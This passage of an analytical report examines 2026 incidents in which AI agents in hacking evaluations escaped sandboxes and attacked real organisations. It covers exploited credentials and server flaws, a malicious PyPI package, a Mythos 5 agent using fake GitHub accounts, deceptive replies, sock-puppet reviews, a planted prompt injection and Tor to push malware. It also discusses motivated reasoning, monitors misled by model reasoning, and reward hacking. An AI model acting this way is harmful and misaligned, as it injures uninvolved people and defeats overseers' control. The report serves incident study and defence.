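The agents needed several unknown flaws, but they also benefited from mistakes that any security engineer would recognize.

| Event | What made it possible | Did it need an unknown flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| First message board, May | A credential that many agents shared | No |
| Control of the package server, 26 June | A flaw in how the server renewed credentials | Yes |
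| Another week of activity, from 27 June | Staff saw the alert but did not stop the run | No |
| Internet access, 8–9 July | Further flaws in the package server | Yes |
| Use of Hugging Face accounts, from 10 July | Credentials already exposed online | No |
| Code on Hugging Face's workers, 11 July | Flaws in how the site processed datasets | Yes |
| Spread through Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Mostly credentials found on the compromised machines | Mostly no |
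| Control of an OpenAI machine, 19 July | A published Linux flaw that OpenAI had not fixed | No |

The unknown flaws are strong evidence of what the agents could do. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog credits OpenAI in its list of fixes with finding eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Unlike the targets in most tests, Artifactory is a commercial product that other companies depend on, and nobody had given the agents a list of its flaws.

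OpenAI used containers, virtual machines and network controls as layers of defence. But the containers had to be able to reach the package server, and the server had to reach the internet, so a flaw in the server let agents bypass the other layers.

Separate credentials for each agent would have prevented the first message board but probably not the second. OpenAI had removed the shared credential by then, but the rebuilt server let anyone create folders, so the agents started the second board without it. The exposed Hugging Face credentials may have mattered more. A human attacker could have signed up for an account, but several agents tried to and OpenAI has found no sign that any succeeded.

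The decision on 27 June not to stop the run looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time, since the agents were taking a hacking test and the responders would have expected to see hacking. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack either. OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests after the outage but restarted them within two days, without understanding what the message board meant. Restarting so soon seems to have been the more serious mistake. A team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June, but in July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know how much it mattered.

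This case included all four steps of the security argument, from existence to consequence, and agents carried out the discovery and exploitation without human direction. They might not have succeeded against an owner who acted on the first alarm. About two months passed between the first message board and the attack on Hugging Face, and for much of that time somebody at OpenAI had seen part of what the agents were doing.

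### OpenAI's reply about safeguards

OpenAI says it deliberately ran the agents without the protections it gives customers, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI, its cyber classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks as dangerous. It also says that auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often agents compromise systems outside their task. It found that its production setup (the harness and standing instructions that customers' agents use) could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

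That is a good reason not to expect an ordinary ChatGPT user's agent to behave like the ones in July. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no absolute rates, so nobody outside the company knows what one hundredth of the original rate is. The technical report also attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to Codex's in another.

A hundredfold reduction per agent may also be less reassuring when there are many agents. In July one agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in its servers, and hundreds joined in later. What matters most is therefore the chance that at least one agent starts an attack. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and, without safeguards, about 10 of them would start one. Each agent's chance is then 0.0005. Cutting it a hundredfold gives 0.000005, and the chance that at least one agent starts an attack is

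1 − (1 − 0.000005)^20,000 ≈ 0.10.

If 200 of the 20,000 would have started one, the chance after the same reduction would be about 86%. These numbers are invented, and real agents influence one another, but the result still depends on a rate that OpenAI has not published.

A filter that looks for hacking requests would catch an ExploitGym task, but it would miss ordinary requests that lead to hacking. The agents that started the trouble in May had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet and work with a protein file. The bookkeeper's assistant could easily get a similar task, such as adding up invoices when one is behind a broken link. In such cases, protection would have to come from checks on what the agent does.

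OpenAI's production safeguards do not protect against models that are still in training or internal testing, where the most capable models first appear. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have reversed the burden of proof on 27 June. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so success on these records is a poor guide to how well the monitoring would detect something new.

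### OpenAI's other disclosures

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of several cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July, a day before OpenAI announced its role in the attack, the company said it had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI's review of the attack also found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services. They had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

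*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two cases that became public in November. In one, a research model wrote its own network software to try to reach the internet after its approved connection failed. In the other, a model tried to mislead AI graders with false notes. Both resemble behaviour that OpenAI had found in its review of the July attack.

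The case that caused the most political trouble happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and became public in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. The agent was doing a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that OpenAI agents may have compromised three other Australian government systems.

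OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but the Australian government waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later drew on officials' emails and text messages to show that there were also delays inside the government.

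## Claude models that reached real companies from a misconfigured test

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get out of their test environment. Two days after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic began checking its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organizations from tests in which someone had left the internet connection open. Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Its 9 September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident and explains the first three differently.

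### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises with fictional scenarios, built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet reachable. The models had their usual safety training but ran without cyber classifiers, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

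| Model | Weaknesses it used | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password left in a file | Administrator access to an outsider's system, one person's information read | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Basic flaws in a company's web application | Credentials and several hundred rows of data taken, a user account deleted | The application stopped responding (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) |
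| Claude Mythos 5 | An unregistered package name, then credentials exposed by a security scanner | Malicious code run on 15 systems, one company's database entered | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Credentials on an exposed debugging page, SQL injection | One company's application compromised, files downloaded | The model stopped by itself |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model downloaded every user's email address, read private data and deleted an account. It recognized that the company was real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason.

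Mythos 5 found a document instructing the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software, and wait for the target to install it. It spent most of the session opening an account there. The model thought it needed a phone number to get an email address, and looked for money to pay for a number, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

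PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, which would make the number less alarming. But one scanner exposed its owner's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

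The internal research model lost its target midway because Irregular's environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and mistook some neighbouring machines for targets meant for other competitors. After breaking into one, it eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving the machine a conflicting network address. It tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. It then found and attacked an outsider's machine. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

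In three of the four cases, the model attacked outsiders after it failed to complete the intended task. OpenAI's troubles in May began the same way, when an agent could not complete a spreadsheet task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they give it to a model, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Six runs in 141,006

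Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, contained break-ins. But Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, including the January incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

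It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents, covering seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither that rate nor six break-ins in 141,006 runs measures how often Claude breaks into a real system when it has the opportunity. That would require counting only the runs in which the connection was open and the model had some reason to use it, and Anthropic hasn't published that number. Suppose the connection was open in 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, and the intended target was out of reach in 50 of those. Six break-ins would then be a rate of 12%. These figures are invented, but the published ones are equally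 consistent with a rate of 12% and a much lower one. The runs also aren't independent, since four of the seven were the same exercise with the same misleading name.

The large scan is better evidence that Anthropic has few other incidents like these in its records, though there were less severe ones. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covers a further disclosure in October about agents that interfered with government sites during tests. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

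### An open connection in place of a new flaw

In the four-step argument, an attacker has to discover a flaw before exploiting it. Here that step took almost no work, because a wrong setting had left the sandbox open to the network, and a program could discover this just by trying to connect and getting a reply.

The flaws in the companies' systems were also ordinary. Claude got in through weak passwords, services that required no password, and SQL injection. Anthropic says Claude neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerability. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in, though even the finished model could write working exploits for only two of the flaws it had found in Firefox. Estimates of what agents can break into should therefore not be based only on how well they find zero-days.

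Better software would not have helped much. Even if the sandbox had run on seL4, a formally verified kernel, the network settings could still have let the agent out without contradicting any theorem about the kernel. Researchers anywhere can look for a flaw in QEMU because every copy of that version has it, but a wrong setting may exist in only one installation, so somebody has to check for it there each time. Anthropic's new rules for testers require such a check before every evaluation.

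Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The instructions could have been a second layer, but they told the model "You do not have internet access", which was false and didn't forbid anything. The new rules call for orders instead, such as "You should not access the internet." The bookkeeper's firm could make the same mistake by telling its assistant that it is unable to open the payroll folder. If the folder's permissions are wrong, the assistant can open it and has no instruction not to.

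No one watching the network stopped the attacks either. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic learned of the open connection only from its own review. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this.

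### The same test partner at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular also ran tests for Anthropic's competitors. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating the site. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

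Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

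Google followed on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, one by guessing passwords and two by using credentials it found in a public repository. A fictional company that shared a real company's name contributed here too. Gemini stopped each time after it identified the target as a real company, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google, which had known since July, told the Wall Street Journal that it had not thought the break-ins warranted disclosure because they did no harm and the model had ended them.

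Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini case and the others, so the four companies' cases are closer to one fault that showed up four times than to four independent findings that their agents attack outsiders. This is a real example of the shared fault in the defence-in-depth calculation. A source also told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side may have expected the other to check the connection.

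The models, though, came from four developers, so that part of the evidence is more independent. All of them attacked real organizations once a hacking exercise gave them a route. After breaking in, some stopped and others continued.

### Whether the models believed the targets were simulated

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the most recent model had stopped. On 31 August, the company blamed both operational security and the models. By September, it had settled on two faults in the models: biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to cause harm to finish a task). It added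 that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Most of the evidence for bias comes from Mythos 5. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, individually and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said that the system was real after about 1% of its actions.

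Some of that gap is reasonable. The copies were asked directly whether each result looked real, while the original model was busy with a task and had been told that it was offline. Anyone who trusts that they are offline should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. But the model had evidence from a whole session, and it never systematically tested whether it was offline.

Resampling gives stronger evidence. Anthropic cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited the model's most recent input, and ran the model again many times to see whether its behaviour changed. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought PyPI was fake, signs that PyPI was real should have made it attack less often.

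| Model | Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| | A flat statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
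| | A direct prohibition from the operator | 0% |
| Internal research model, where it had stopped | None | 94.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 100% |
| | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 0% |

The percentages can be compared only within each model, because "carrying on" meant something different in each experiment. For Opus 4.7, it included harmless actions such as reading public pages.

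With the signs of reality added, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't have been the main thing that allowed it to proceed. Certainty did matter, since the flat statement stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

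Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent actions influence it more than an instruction it has just read. If so, a rule given at the start of a task that takes thousands of actions may have little effect by the end.

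Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic interrupted its transcript with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter. It seems to have assumed that a company reachable from the exercise must have agreed to take part. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made none because the model already believed that.

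The results for the internal research model undercut the July post's main source of comfort. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

1 − 0.945^20 ≈ 0.68.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. If they weren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely. A proper way to quit helped far more. When the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The January model had asked for such a command.

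Anthropic also examined the models with interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In 44 of the 234 actions in which it called its surroundings simulated, one tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

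### Replications in a simulated internet

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built new tests. In one, the model worked on a realistic but simulated internet and could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the model's surroundings. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. A second test gave the model ordinary programming and data tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

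| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted escape in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasizes the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for its two newest models. But the older Opus 4.7 scored lower still, at 22%, even though it had attacked a real company in four runs. A score of 30% therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would behave well on an open connection. The escape results show a clearer improvement over time.

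The company says the auditor in the replications actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. It adds that nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. It also says the scores depend on how the auditor works, so small differences between models may mean little.

The most awkward problem with the replications is that every model that acted harmfully said its surroundings were fake in some way, and it was right. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots, which was also correct, since an AI wrote their messages. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would be harmless if it could always recognize one. Mythos 5 can't, because it used the same justification in the real incidents and was wrong. The replications can't be used to estimate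 how often it would make that mistake.

In a third test, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's finding that rewarding unintended shortcuts can contribute to such attacks.

### Training, and monitors that believed the model

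Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it found parts of training where a model might learn it. Many training tasks use imitation websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card, on the grounds that nothing was real. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

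Anthropic also now calls its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release a mistake. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. It released the other version because staff found it more usable and evaluations showed only a small difference in alignment. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

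Anthropic's standard protections would probably have helped. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, though mainly because they block hacking exercises in general. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's run looked so much like a legitimate exercise.

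A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse in the most important case, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways companies now supervise agents, but here it made the monitor less effective, even though Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone. After the incidents, Anthropic built newer monitors to stop sandbox escapes as they happen. These reliably caught all of this behaviour, but Anthropic designed them knowing what to look for.

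The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing these disclosures. The company said its arguments probably still supported the previous rating of "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks that it and Anthropic can extend. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as Anthropic employees. METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents. Nearly all the evidence about why the models attacked still comes from Anthropic, which trained them, though it has released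 the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation.

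## UK government tests in which agents targeted real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests to find out how much a capable attacker could do with the latest models. It deliberately gave the agents an open internet connection so they could download tools, whereas the tests in which Claude reached real companies had one by mistake. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes how some of the agents then targeted people who had nothing to do with the tests.

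AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one by running a capture-the-flag challenge on each. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, which it calls "unsanctioned". All 19 took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
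|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. Some agents on the new range had also received the instructions for the old one, which wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Those instructions probably led them to try other routes, but they can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because some did so in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

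### The attempt on an open-source project

Anyone can propose a change to a typical open-source project, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. An attacker who gets harmful code accepted can reach everyone who later installs the software. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the most serious case began. A Mythos 5 agent failed to solve the challenge within the rules, then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub. It searched GitHub for a project the machine might be downloading and settled on one whose developers had no link to the test. Even a successful attack on that project would not have solved the challenge.

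The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented identity and proposed a change containing hidden malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer about it. The agent then altered the code to look harmless and argued with Demir, at one point claiming the malware was left over from private testing. The agent also used a second account to say it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, the agent planned to delay this comment so it would look independent.

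Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

### The other actions and how AISI found them

The same agent tried other ways to reach the project. It emailed two developers under false names and attached malicious files to some of the emails. It also posted a bug report containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant for the maintainer's own coding agent.

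Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, much as OpenAI's agents had shared credentials on their message board. Agents also created malicious GitHub projects, appealed an account suspension, and opened hidden connections that made tools inside the test environment reachable from the internet.

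AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions on new accounts. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI then suspended its staff's access to four models and notified GitHub and the people affected.

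The response was fast, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so detection depended on the agent triggering a general network alarm. An agent that could open accounts without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Willison (2026) was not surprised by the attacks because AISI had removed the classifiers and put no limits on the network. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

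That is a fair criticism of the test, but it makes the agents sound more obedient than they were. AISI asked them to break into a simulated network but did not ask them to deceive anybody, and most runs involved no such behaviour.

### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a general rate

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this figure depends heavily on how often AISI used each model. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43) and about 1% for the other six models combined (1 of 79).

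These figures do not measure the chance that an agent in ordinary use will attack a stranger. The bookkeeper's assistant would face few of the conditions in AISI's test. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The 21% rate is uncertain even for Mythos 5 under AISI's conditions. If the runs were independent, 9 in 43 would be consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. But some agents picked up accounts and messages that earlier agents had left, so one agent's behaviour could make the same behaviour more likely in later ones.

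The 19 actions are even less independent. AISI traces them mainly to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent mistakenly decided that a project was part of the test, and the malicious change, the second account, the emails and the hidden instruction all followed from that mistake. The actions are good evidence of how far an agent may go after such a mistake, but much weaker evidence of how often agents make one.

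### People as the weakness

No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. GitHub's permissions also worked. Only someone with authority over the project could accept the change, so the agent had to persuade a maintainer or steal a maintainer's credentials, and it tried both.

The possible flaw in this case was that a maintainer might trust a plausible stranger. The agent found people to try this on, but its attack failed. AISI found no resulting harm, so the case does not support consequence, the fourth step of the four-step argument.

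The third step, exploitation, came closer to success. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison describes, an outsider ran some of the malicious code, which briefly gave the agent access to that person's sandbox. The attack failed because the outsider had expected the code to be malicious and had isolated it first.

There is a good case that the defence worked. The agent tried several approaches over more than a day but did not get its code accepted. GitHub suspended an account, a member of the public recognized the malware, and the maintainer refused the change. Even if the maintainer had accepted it, the damage might have been limited, because people had downloaded the project's releases only a few times, according to AISI's researchers.

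AISI is less reassured, describing the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. In August it credited a maintainer with catching the malicious code, but SC Media later reported that Demir was the first to raise the alarm. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have noticed without him. Many projects have no outsider reading proposed changes, and even Demir began to waver when two accounts disagreed with him.

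A single failed attempt is weak evidence in either direction. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that people catch 90% of such attacks or only 50%. After one catch, the probability that the true figure is 90% rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

Ten independent catches in a row would raise it above 99%, but several attempts against one project are not independent. AISI had records of every run, which is an advantage over most reports of failed attacks. It would probably have learned of a success too, so there is less reason to worry that only the failures became public.

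Software updates can't fix misplaced trust. Outside tests, agents have also pressured people. Anthropic describes how an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, to make him accept its code, which he had rejected.

Rules that don't depend on anyone's judgement can help. If a bookkeeper receives an email giving new bank details for a supplier and a second message confirming them, the same agent may have sent both. A rule that the bookkeeper must call the supplier on the number already on file would protect the firm however convincing the messages were.

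### What AISI found when it replayed the incident

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

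With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 facts it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence about the maintainer, though not perfectly. Mythos 5 was harder to stop in these tests than in Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident.

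Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", which is similar to what Anthropic had called biased reasoning after its own incidents.

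They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
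| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5's reason was mostly that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. For Mythos 5, the barriers included checks against automated sign-ups and blocked email, so ordinary obstacles stop some attacks, at least until a model learns to get past them.

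The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra may overstate how readily it would attack on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Still, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when the people involved were real. OpenAI has found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

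Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day in October and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Constantin reports that in Anthropic's replays, too, newer models began the attack far less often.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring of evaluations, and changing how it designs them. AISI has also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, separate from METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.
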